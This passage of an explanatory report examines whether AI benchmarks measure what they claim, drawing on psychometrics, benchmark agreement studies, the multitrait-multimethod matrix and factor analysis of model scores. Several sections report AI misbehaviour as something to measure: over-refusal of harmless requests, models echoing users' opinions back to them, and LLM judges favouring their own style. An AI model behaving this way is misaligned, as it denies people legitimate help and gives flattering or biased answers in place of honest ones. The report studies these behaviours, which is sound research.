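Kim and colleagues then used some models to judge others, counting an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, another model gets 70 right, and both are wrong on 15. The judge wrongly rejects the other model's 5 correct answers to questions the judge got wrong. If the two give the same answer to a third of the questions both got wrong, the judge also accepts 5 wrong answers, and the measured score is still 70%. If they give the same answer to 60% of those questions, it accepts 9 and the score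 rises to 74%. When Kim and colleagues tested real models, judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

Changing the type of judge may not remove the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with decision models, a different kind of automated judge. The judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels, and the LLMs repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The data could not distinguish between possible causes, such as similar training and a tendency to avoid top marks. The study tested only two decision models, so the result may not hold for others.

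Finally, many results may come from one source. In Costa's audit of the evidence behind AI forecasts, 16 sources contributed quantitative results, but 52 of the 71 results (73.2%) came from a single programme, METR's measurements of time horizons. Costa measured this concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each source's share of the results. The index was 0.542, of which METR accounted for 0.536. The results were therefore as concentrated as if 1.85 sources (1/0.542) had contributed equally.

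The 52 results share tasks and a scoring process, so they are not independent checks, and a fault in the tasks could affect them all. Costa does not criticise METR for this, but too few other programmes follow the same systems over time to estimate any bias peculiar to METR's method. The audit covers a selected sample of the field, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. The figure of 1.85 also counts suppliers, not independent errors, since two suppliers that use the same judge could make the same mistakes.

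### Whether flaws average out

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* is more optimistic about large collections of benchmarks. It acknowledges that individual benchmarks have leaks, wrong answer keys and other faults, but expects many separate measurements to improve estimates of an ability "simply by the law of large numbers". This is reasonable for faults that differ from one benchmark to the next. For example, occasional mistakes that separate teams of annotators make in their answer keys will mostly cancel out.

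Leaked test problems may cause errors that averaging does not remove. Suppose ten benchmarks have unrelated errors with a standard deviation of 6 points, and one model also gains 8 points on all ten because its developer trained it on leaked problems. Averaging the benchmarks reduces the unrelated error to about 1.9 points, but the model's average is still 8 points too high. If every model had gained the same 8 points, the gain would not change their ranking. The thesis then fits a statistical model to the scores instead of averaging them, but this cannot remove an error common to all the benchmarks unless the analyst has outside information or makes an assumption about that error.

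Mukundan and colleagues, who warned about shared bias, explain that when two explanations fit every available observation equally well, more observations of the same kind cannot show which is true. For example, ten more public benchmarks would not distinguish a model that reasons well from one that has memorised public benchmarks, but a single set of unpublished problems might.

### Choosing tests with different biases

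Epidemiologists have the most practical advice on this, because they often cannot run the experiment that would answer their question. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, ask researchers to use at least two approaches to the same question, name the main sources of bias in each, and state which way each bias should push the result. Ideally, some of the biases push in opposite directions.

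For the olympiad claim, an evaluator could use two tests. One uses published problems and probably overstates a model's ability. The other uses equally difficult new problems and a strict marking program, which probably understates that ability by rejecting answers in unusual formats. If the model scores 75% on the first test and 72% on the second, neither bias is likely to be large, since either one would have pushed the scores apart. Scores of 75% and 20% would mean that at least one test was badly wrong. Two published sets with generous marking could both give 75% whether or not they greatly overstated the model's ability.

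Lawlor and colleagues do not count several statistical analyses of one dataset as triangulation, because they all share its measurement errors. *Triangulation in biomedical research* similarly notes that misdiagnosed patients in a dataset can bias several methods in the same direction. By this standard, applying five scoring formulas to one set of answers checks the formulas but does not count as triangulation.

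*Evidence triangulation in health research* (Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith, 2025) advises researchers to start with the main weakness of the existing evidence and look for a source that doesn't share it. For example, medical records usually describe patients' illnesses well but contain little about their social circumstances, while surveys often do the reverse. The paper also describes the *negative control*, a comparison in which the suspected cause should have almost no effect. To find out whether smoking during pregnancy affects a child's weight through the womb, researchers can also look at the father's smoking. If his smoking is just as strongly associated with the child's weight, something else about the family is probably responsible. The do-nothing agent that passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks served as a negative control, because an agent that does nothing should pass almost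 none.

*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing complementary approaches in advance and carrying them out together, instead of collecting whatever studies already exist. An evaluator who does this is less free to call two tests independent after seeing that they agree.

Researchers can also test whether indicators are independent. According to Kuorikoski and Marchionni, neuroscientists came to trust fMRI after researchers electrically stimulated a macaque's brain and the scanner reliably detected the stimulation, although the physics of the signal was still poorly understood. AI evaluators could similarly change features that their tests share, for example by replacing the judge on several benchmarks at once or turning multiple-choice questions into open ones, and see whether the scores all move together.

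## Testing whether benchmarks of one concept agree and benchmarks of different concepts differ

An evaluator who cannot run such experiments can look for the effect of a shared format in existing scores. Campbell and Fiske designed their multitrait-multimethod matrix for this purpose. It requires scores for at least two constructs from at least two methods, because with only one of either, the evaluator could not separate the influence of the construct from that of the method.

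### Reading the matrix

Suppose an evaluator tests a group of models on reasoning and on factual knowledge. Each construct has one multiple-choice test and one test with written answers, which an LLM judge scores. Here are invented correlations across the models:

| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Knowledge, multiple choice | Reasoning, written | Knowledge, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
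| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.45 | (0.92) | | |
| Reasoning, written | **0.65** | 0.25 | (0.85) | |
| Knowledge, written | 0.20 | **0.60** | 0.50 | (0.88) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. The figures in bold are correlations between two measures of the same construct that use different methods. Campbell and Fiske recommended four comparisons:

1. The bold figures should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. This is the evidence of convergent validity, and 0.65 and 0.60 would satisfy most readers.
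2. Each bold figure should be higher than the correlations between tests that share neither construct nor method, here 0.25 and 0.20. Campbell and Fiske admitted that this sounds too obvious to mention, but found that published tests often failed it.
3. Each bold figure should also be higher than the correlations between different constructs measured in the same way, here 0.45 and 0.50.
4. The constructs should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the evaluator uses. Checking this takes at least three constructs. For example, if reasoning is closer to knowledge than to politeness on multiple-choice tests, the same should be true of written ones.

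The table also shows a method effect. Reasoning and knowledge correlate at 0.20 to 0.25 when the methods differ, but at 0.45 to 0.50 when the method is the same. Suppose the LLM judge also gave higher scores to one style of writing, which raised the correlation between the two written tests to 0.80. The written reasoning test would then correlate more with a test of knowledge than with the other test of reasoning, and the unchanged 0.65 between the two reasoning tests would be much weaker evidence that both measure reasoning.

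Campbell and Fiske found few complete matrices in the psychological literature, and most of those were discouraging. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Other tests failed because they correlated too strongly with tests of a different trait. In a 1936 study, three subtests of social intelligence correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but at 0.31 to 0.48 with the subtests of the same type in a test of general mental alertness. The results gave no reason to think social intelligence was a separate ability. In a paper accepted in October 2025, Marsh and colleagues extended the method to use latent correlations, which are correlations between the estimated constructs instead of the raw scores.

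In AI research, studies of "personality" have come closest to the original design. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) gave 18 models two questionnaires about the same five traits, of 300 and 44 items, and varied the prompts to get 1,250 sets of answers from each model. One standard required correlations between measures of the same trait to exceed those between different traits by an average of at least 0.40. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions met the standards more often. But both questionnaires use rating scales, so agreement between them is nearer the reliability end of Campbell and Fiske's continuum. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a matrix to compare two questionnaires across 25 models, and also collected ratings of 2,500 responses to prompts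 designed to reveal behaviour. The models' descriptions of themselves did not match how they behaved.

In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose a more general matrix for language models, in which the methods are changes to the prompt, such as paraphrase and translation. However, they pair each construct with its own set of methods, so no method covers several constructs and an evaluator cannot make the third comparison. They also exclude logic, arithmetic and code, so their framework could not settle a claim about olympiad problems.

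### Earlier comparisons of AI benchmarks

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether safety benchmarks measure something different from general capability. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score per model, using the weighted total that captured the most variation between models (71% of it, among 26 chat models). They then correlated this score with each safety benchmark. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, also correlate at about 0.82. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, so a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one. Some safety scores were lower for more capable models, which were, for example, more likely to repeat a user's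 opinion back to them (a correlation of −0.67 with the safety score).

The choice of scoring formula could matter as much as the subject. Ren and colleagues studied calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches the share of answers it gets right. One common measure, the Brier score, correlated at 0.96 with accuracy, while another, root mean squared calibration error, correlated at only 0.20. The Brier score adds a second term to the squared calibration error:

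P(1 − P)

Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09 (lower is better), so the more accurate model appears better calibrated.

A high correlation with capability does not prove that a safety benchmark is invalid. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, even a perfect measure of truthfulness would correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues' results are better evidence about the source of progress than about the validity of the benchmarks. When a safety score rises with capability, an improvement in that score does not show that the developer did anything specifically for safety.

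Benchmark designers often use a simpler check, which *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) calls *benchmark agreement testing*. They correlate models' scores on a new benchmark with the same models' scores on an established one. For example, *LiveBench* (2024) reported a correlation of 0.91 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and 0.88 with Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 judges the answers. Two versions of GPT-4 did much better on Arena-Hard than on LiveBench, probably because GPT-4 favours its own style. Designers take high agreement as a sign that a new benchmark measures the same ability as the old one, and low agreement as a sign that it measures something new. Almost any result can therefore look like a success unless the designers predicted it.

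Perlitz and colleagues analysed more than 50 benchmarks and found that arbitrary choices in how agreement is tested strongly affected the results. One such choice is which benchmark to compare against. Model rankings on the Alpaca benchmark correlated at 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but at 0.57 with MT-Bench, although people treat Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench as measures of similar abilities. The correlation between those two ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on how many models were compared. Agreement was also lower among models of similar strength. Perlitz and colleagues advise designers to compare a new benchmark with the average of several others, use at least ten randomly chosen models, and report agreement for both wide and narrow ranges of ability. They accept a benchmark if its correlation is no more than one standard deviation below the average for other benchmarks, rather than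 using a fixed threshold.

Together these changes cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. They make the check more repeatable, but not necessarily more valid. If the correlations follow a bell curve, about 84% of benchmarks will pass the relative threshold, even if all of them agree poorly with the reference.

Later work has added checks but has not settled on a standard. The conference version of Perlitz and colleagues' paper, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, still describes a field with no standardized procedures. *Benchmark²* (2026) combines agreement between rankings with measures of how well a benchmark separates models and how often a weaker model beats a stronger one from the same family on an item. It covers 15 benchmarks but only 11 models, barely above the recommended minimum. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared three benchmarks for LLM judges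 and found that ten of 21 judges moved at least four places between one ranking and another. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench, which tests whether a judge shares people's preferences, and 19th on JudgeBench, which tests whether it recognises correct answers. Some of this movement reflects the difference in what the benchmarks test, but the judges' scores on MT-Bench were also close together, so a small change in score could move a judge several places.

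### Adapting the matrix to 56 benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues made a much broader comparison, running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They could not use Campbell and Fiske's design directly because it requires every method to cover every construct, and AI researchers did not plan their benchmarks this way. Researchers also tend to define their concepts loosely, and have validated few if any benchmarks well enough to serve as a standard for the rest.

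Desai and colleagues therefore compared groups of benchmarks. They took a short phrase from each benchmark's paper stating what the benchmark measures, and gave benchmarks with similar phrases the same label, called an *assigned concept*. They used HELM's own categories for the HELM benchmarks that had them. This produced 17 benchmarks of four capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization) and 39 of seven safety concepts (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias). If the labels are accurate, models should rank similarly on benchmarks with the same label and less similarly on benchmarks with different labels.

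The main analysis excluded eight benchmarks. On four, the best model scored barely higher than the median one, so the scores could not separate the models. On the other four, three models ranked differently than they had in HELM's published results, apparently because of how they formatted their answers. The prompt for one of these, bAbI, told models to reply with a single word, but 52 of the benchmark's 1,000 questions required a two-step route such as "west north". On those questions, 47 models scored zero.

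For the remaining 48 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues calculated Spearman correlations, which compare rankings instead of scores. A value of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other.

They also looked at individual answers on the 37 benchmarks that score each item as right or wrong. For this they used a simple model from item response theory:

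P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Suppose a language model has an ability (θ) of 1 on benchmark A and −1 on benchmark B. On an item with a difficulty (b) of 0, its chance of success is 73% if the item is from A and 27% if it is from B. Someone who assumed that both benchmarks measured the same ability might estimate that ability as 0 and predict 50% in both cases.

For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues hid a random 20% of the answers and predicted them twice, first assuming that each model has one ability shared across both benchmarks, then assuming that it has a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The gain from assuming separate abilities is the difference between the two AUCs. A gain near zero means one ability describes both benchmarks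 about as well as two.

### Agreement within concepts and between them

Average correlations between benchmarks with the same label were 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety concepts. Within refusal, safety detection and bias, many correlations were close to zero or negative. The predictions of individual answers followed a similar pattern:

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
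|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| One ethics, one capability | 0.012 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Some safety concepts may be formative, with parts that need not correlate, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. In other cases, the benchmarks reward different behaviour. One "bias" benchmark lowers a model's score when its income predictions differ between demographic groups, while another raises the score when the model treats groups differently in contexts that justify it. A consistent, sensible model could therefore rank high on only one of them.

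The correlations did not distinguish reasoning from knowledge. Excluding summarization, benchmarks with different capability labels correlated as highly on average as benchmarks with the same label. The table even shows a smaller gain for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks. Summarization was distinct from the other capabilities, but this may be a method effect, because both summarization benchmarks, and no others in the study, use ROUGE-2, a score based on the two-word sequences that a summary shares with a reference text.

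Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety concepts. This agrees with Ren and colleagues' findings, but the correlations differed by only 0.04 on average. Scoring can also mix capability with caution. WMDP tests for knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions, so its score is not a good measure of its knowledge.

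The clearest success was over-refusal, or turning down harmless requests. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to do worse on over-refusal, with an average correlation of −0.42. Three datasets (OR-Bench, XSTest and SGXSTest) supplied scores for both concepts, and the same LLM judge marked both. This setup is close to Campbell and Fiske's third comparison, and the shared method did not make the two concepts look alike.

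The gain of 0.062 is weaker evidence that refusal and over-refusal are separate traits. An AI model that refused every request would get full marks for refusal and none for over-refusal, so a single tendency to refuse could produce opposite scores. The statistical model with one shared ability cannot represent this, because it assumes that more ability improves both scores. Desai and colleagues reversed the scoring of privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks to avoid this problem, but they report no reversal for refusal or over-refusal. Whether or not the traits are separate, an evaluator needs both scores, because a good result on one often comes with a bad result on the other.

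### Format against concept

Several bias benchmarks score race and gender separately, which allowed another comparison of method with concept. If these scores measure racial and gender bias, gender scores from two benchmarks should agree more than the gender and race scores from one benchmark. Desai and colleagues found the opposite. Correlations between scores from the same benchmark were on average 0.72 higher than correlations between scores for the same demographic category on different benchmarks.

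For the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, they then used a regression to estimate how strongly a shared concept and a shared answer format each predicted the correlation between two benchmarks. The formats were multiple choice, short answers that a program matches to a key, and free answers that an LLM judge scores. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between LLM judges and all other formats, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

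These coefficients probably overstate how well the study separated format from concept. In this group, LLM judges scored only refusal benchmarks, and they scored all of those except the multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, so the effect of using a judge is hard to distinguish from the effect of measuring refusal. The SG-Bench result does suggest a format effect, because it ranked models more like multiple-choice tests of other concepts than like other refusal benchmarks, but it is a single case. The race and gender scores are better evidence that benchmark design can outweigh the intended concept, because the same demographic categories appear in several designs.

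### Testing whether a benchmark has the wrong label

BBQ is a bias benchmark with questions about short scenes. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that the scene does not say. A model might choose John because of a stereotype, but it might also choose him because it reasons poorly. An earlier study had already found that BBQ accuracy varied with scores on reasoning tests. Desai and colleagues checked this with a *relabeling test*, which works as follows:

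1. Choose the benchmark to examine, its current concept and a plausible alternative.
2. Correlate its ranking of models with the ranking from every other benchmark of the current concept. Ignore any minus signs and take the average.
3. Do the same with the benchmarks of the alternative concept.
4. Subtract the first average from the second. A positive result favours the alternative.
5. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the model families (Desai and colleagues used 5,000) to find out how much the result depends on which models the study included.

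Suppose a benchmark correlates at 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20 with three bias benchmarks, and at 0.40, 0.30 and 0.35 with three reasoning benchmarks. The averages are 0.20 and 0.35, and the relabeling statistic is the second minus the first, or 0.15. A positive value means the benchmark is closer to the other concept than to the one it is labeled with. The measured statistic for BBQ accuracy was also 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. A second bias benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, was closer to knowledge than to bias, with a statistic of 0.14. As a control, Desai and colleagues compared OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, with three capability concepts. Its statistics ranged from −0.62 to −0.52, which strongly supports its existing label.

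The result of the relabeling test also depends on the quality of the other benchmarks. If the other bias benchmarks correlate with almost nothing, even a perfect measure of bias could correlate more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with them. The test also ignores minus signs, so a benchmark can be relabeled with a concept it correlates negatively with. DecodingTrust-Fair, the benchmark of income predictions, correlates negatively with knowledge. A model that knows more about real inequality may predict larger gaps between groups and so get a worse fairness score. Knowledge may therefore influence the score, but calling DecodingTrust-Fair a knowledge test would be misleading.

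Ren and colleagues' results suggest a more specific explanation for BBQ's link with reasoning. The benchmark has ambiguous questions, like the one about the gym, and others where the text gives the answer, which the designers included as a contrast. Ren and colleagues found that scores on the ambiguous questions correlated at −0.37 with general capability, and scores on the others at 0.77. Desai and colleagues averaged accuracy over both kinds, so the second kind may account for much of the link. An evaluator could keep the ambiguous questions and still reject the average as a measure of bias. Developers have still relied on overall BBQ accuracy, and BBQ was the only bias benchmark in the release reports for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

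### Which results survive the study's limits

Desai and colleagues chose the labels, and other researchers might group the benchmarks differently. "Unsafe behaviour", for example, combines knowledge about weapons with a tendency to flatter users. Narrower labels might produce stronger agreement, so it may still be possible to measure safety concepts consistently. But the weak correlations show that a model's rank on one benchmark of "bias" or "refusal" is often a poor guide to its rank on another.

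The result for reasoning and knowledge is less secure, because the study did not remove the effect of general ability. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and such large differences in size can affect almost every score. Suppose reasoning tests correlate at 0.7 with general ability and knowledge tests at 0.9. Two reasoning tests might correlate at 0.63 with each other, and a reasoning test might also correlate at 0.63 with a knowledge test. After removing general ability, the first correlation would be about 0.27:

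(0.63 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.27

The second would be zero, because 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Concepts can therefore differ even when the correlations are equal. Desai and colleagues suggest removing the main component of the scores in future work. Random error could also hide a difference, because it weakens some benchmarks' correlations more than others', and MATH contributed only 30 items. The results do not show that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability, but for now evaluators should not treat a high score on a reasoning benchmark as evidence of something separate from knowledge.

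Comparing individual answers also has a weakness, because it assumes that each benchmark measures a single ability. Its results sometimes conflicted with the rankings. CALM, a bias benchmark, and EntityMatching, a reasoning benchmark, ranked models fairly similarly (a correlation of 0.57), yet assuming that they measure separate abilities improved predictions by 0.063, slightly more than the average for refusal and over-refusal. Desai and colleagues treat neither method as decisive in such cases.

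Desai and colleagues tested whether nine main results depended on the age of the models by repeating them separately on the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later. Eight held in both groups, and the gap in agreement between capability and safety concepts grew from 0.21 to 0.38. The exception was the OR-Bench control, which still favoured the over-refusal label, but its interval included zero. All nine results also held when a different LLM judge rescored four of the benchmarks. The rescoring is a limited check on method effects, since two judges can make the same errors, and it does not remove the overlap between refusal and LLM judging.

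Collecting the data took about 1,050 hours of computing on H200 chips, which few benchmark builders could afford to repeat. A builder with a new benchmark can instead run it on some of the same models and compare the results with Desai and colleagues' published scores. Perlitz and colleagues' minimum of ten models is a reasonable starting point, though a larger and more varied set would give steadier correlations. Comparing individual answers also requires a record of each model's result on every item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that such records should be a normal part of publishing an evaluation.

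## Combining many scores into a few capabilities

The 48 benchmarks in Desai and colleagues' main analysis form 1,128 pairs, too many to interpret one at a time. Factor analysis and item response theory condense a table of results into a few estimated capabilities. Factor analysis can also estimate a general ability and separate it from more specific ones, a step that Desai and colleagues left for later work.

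### Factor analysis

The analyst starts with a table that has one row for each model and one column for each test, and rescales every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Factor analysis treats each score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors, plus an error:

score on test j = λⱼ₁f₁ + λⱼ₂f₂ + … + eⱼ

Here f₁ and f₂ are the model's levels on the factors. Each λ is a *loading*, which expresses how strongly a factor affects the test, and eⱼ is everything peculiar to that test, including random error. This is the equation for reflective indicators with more than one construct. Here are some invented loadings:

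| Test | General ability | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Geometry | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| History | 0.7 | 0 |
| Law | 0.6 | 0 |

If the two factors are unrelated, the expected correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. Algebra and geometry should correlate at 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.76, and algebra and history at 0.49. The factors account for 0.7² + 0.5², or 74%, of the variance in algebra scores, and the other 26% is error.

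In practice, an analyst has only the correlations and must infer the loadings from them. Software searches for the loadings that come closest to reproducing the correlations, which requires more tests than the four in this example, and then estimates each model's level on each factor. Analysts often report the largest factor's share of the *common variance*, the variance that the factors explain. In the example, the squared loadings add up to 1.98 for general ability and 0.41 for mathematics, so general ability accounts for 83% of the common variance.

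The analyst names each factor, for example "mathematics", by looking at which tests have high loadings on it. Different sets of loadings can reproduce the same correlations equally well, so the analyst needs a further rule, called a *rotation*, to choose among them. In an *exploratory* analysis, the software estimates every loading. In a *confirmatory* analysis, the analyst sets some loadings to zero beforehand, such as those of the history and law tests on the mathematics factor, and tests whether the remaining loadings can explain the data.

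The analyst must also decide how many factors to keep. A common method, *parallel analysis*, uses *eigenvalues*, which measure how much of the total variance lies along each independent direction in the data. With twelve standardised tests, the eigenvalues add up to 12, so their average is 1. Even random numbers produce some eigenvalues above 1 by chance. The analyst therefore generates many random tables of the same size and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than nearly all the random ones.

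Instead of factor analysis, AI researchers often use a closely related method called *principal component analysis*. It has no error term, so it counts quirks of one benchmark's format or answer key as part of the capabilities it extracts.

### Item response theory

Item response theory starts from a more detailed table, with one column for each item and a right or wrong answer in each cell. A widely used version has three parameters for each item:

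P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

As in the simpler version that Desai and colleagues used, θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The item's *discrimination*, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. For example, if a four-option question has a difficulty of 0, a discrimination of 1 and a guessing chance of 0.25, models with abilities of −2, 0 and 2 have a 34%, 62.5% and 91% chance of answering correctly. If the discrimination were 2, the figures would be 26%, 62.5% and 99%, so the question would better separate weak models from strong ones.

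The results are an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, on the same scale. An analyst can then compare two models that answered different questions, if enough other models answered questions from both sets. But adding 3 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero. Analysts often set zero at the average ability of the models in the sample. A model with an ability of 1 is then one unit above that average, and its ability will fall if the analyst adds stronger models.

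### Why AI models make awkward test-takers

Psychologists developed both methods for large samples of people. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by Ryan Kearns, gives three reasons to doubt that language models form a comparable population. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests. The population changes much faster than a human one. Known design features, above all a model's size, also influence almost every score.

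Many models are also closely related, and a leaderboard may list one model several times under different settings. Costa cites simulations in which small or clustered samples of models made item difficulty estimates and rankings unstable. Item response theory also assumes that success on one item is independent of success on another once we know a model's ability, and contamination breaks this assumption.

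These problems may help to explain why researchers disagree about how many capabilities there are. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) summarizes earlier work, including an analysis of 29 models on 27 tasks that produced three factors and an analysis of 60 models on 44 benchmarks that produced eight. The number of factors depends as much on the rule for keeping them as on the data, so an evaluator should not treat that number as a discovery about AI until several rules and samples produce the same one.

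### The general factor and its rivals

In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general ability to explain it. Language models show the same pattern. The average correlation between tests was 0.56 in a 2023 study of 29 models by Ryan Burnell and colleagues and 0.73 in a 2024 study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac.

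Ilić and Gignac first tried a confirmatory analysis based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which Freiesleben suggests as a starting point for AI. According to Kearns, they could not get an acceptable fit. They settled on a factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge, plus a general factor that affected every test and accounted for about 66% of the variance in scores. An evaluator who adopts the theory should expect to revise it, although one failure on one leaderboard does not rule it out.

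A general factor can appear in AI models' scores without a general ability, for at least two reasons. Larger models do better at almost everything, and so do newer ones. Suppose coding scores and law scores each correlate at 0.8 with release date, because developers improve both every year, and are otherwise unrelated. They will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a factor analysis will find a strong common factor. Positive correlations between all tests are therefore as consistent with several capabilities that improve together as with a single capability. Two reasoning benchmarks could agree because of size or date alone.

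### A model that includes size

Kearns tested the size explanation on 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using their scores on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, such as parsing logical formulas, detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. Scores on different subtasks correlated at 0.64 on average. After Kearns removed the part of each score that a model's size could predict, the average correlation fell to 0.48, so most of the agreement remained.

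An ordinary factor analysis with five factors produced one dominant factor, with 72% of the common variance. A curve based on the logarithm of model size explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns concluded that the factor was a stand-in for size and proposed a *structured capabilities model*, which has two steps:

capability = w × log(size) + remainder

transformed score = loadings × capabilities + error

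In the first step, size influences the capabilities, as in *scaling laws*, the formulas developers use to predict performance from size. In the second step, the capabilities produce the scores with some error, as in factor analysis. The transformation accounts for guessing and for the way scores level off near 100%. On a task with two options, a rise from 95% to 99% counts about five times as much as a rise from 75% to 79%.

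Kearns compared this model with two alternatives. The comparison with factor analysis on the same transformed scores gave mixed results. The structured model reproduced the correlations slightly less well, with an approximation error (a standard measure of misfit) of 0.068, compared with 0.062 for factor analysis. It did better on the Akaike information criterion, which measures how probable a model makes the observed data and adds a penalty for each extra parameter, scoring 218,743 against 222,038. Lower is better on both measures. These results are good evidence that an AI model's size helps to explain its scores, but not that the general factor is an illusion.

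The change in the factors supports that conclusion even less. In the structured model, the largest factor explained 41% of the common variance instead of 72%, and the next explained 36%. But factor analysis without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, on the transformed scores. So nearly all of the drop came from transforming the scores rather than from including size. The three largest factors in the structured model also still correlated with size.

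The other alternative was *observational scaling laws*, which use principal component analysis to extract capabilities. For each subtask, Kearns estimated capabilities from the other 18, used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how those capabilities related to the hidden subtask, and then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The structured model had an average squared error of 1.156, compared with 1.473 for the scaling laws and 3.561 for predictions from size alone.

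The difference between 1.156 and 1.473 was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). The structured model won on 12 of 19 subtasks, but it would win at least that many 18% of the time if each method were equally likely to win each subtask. One subtask, about the order of events in time, accounts for around 70% of the advantage. Without it, the averages are about 0.89 and 0.99. Both methods clearly beat size alone, but the thesis does not establish that the structured model predicts better than the scaling laws. All 19 subtasks were also multiple choice, so any of these capabilities could include skill with that format.

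### One capability or many?

Many companies do not publish the size of their strongest models, so Zhu used release date instead. The data came from the 6 July 2026 version of a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models under uniform conditions. After removing models with too few scores, Zhu had 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations (each a model at a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort).

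Four of the twelve benchmarks were "economic", meaning they imitate paid work. GDPval covers professional tasks, Terminal-Bench covers work at a computer's command line, τ³-Banking covers banking procedures, and τ²-Bench covers other tasks that require tools. The remaining eight covered scientific knowledge, coding, physics, long documents and following instructions. The main analysis used only the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve. These are models that someone chose to test on the economic benchmarks, so the results may not apply to other models.

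Buyers would like to know whether the economic benchmarks measure anything that a general score misses. Zhu set standards for answering this in a plan that, according to its file records, predates the data by 59 minutes:

| Question | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does one factor dominate? | Over 50% of common variance | 74.5%: met |
| Does that factor track release date? | Date explains at least 30% of its variance, more than for any other factor | 50.5%: met |
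| Does it shrink after adjusting for date? | By at least 15 percentage points | 14.9 points: not met |
| Do economic benchmarks form their own factor? | A factor that passes parallel analysis and on which all four load mainly | Only one factor passed: not met |
| Do several factors predict economic scores better than one index? | Gain clearly above zero, and most of the four benchmarks favour it | Gain of 0.037: met with linear methods |

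To adjust for date, Zhu fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model was above or below the line. The share of the largest factor then fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points, just short of Zhu's 15-point standard. The shortfall means little, because Zhu had based the standard on a misreading of Kearns's figures of 72% and 41%, and the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points. When the analysis included only one configuration per base model, 89 in all, the drop was 24.1 points. The adjustment also removes real progress, since newer models are better partly because developers have improved them. The result therefore shows what the benchmarks measure beyond a model's date, not what they would measure if dates had no effect.

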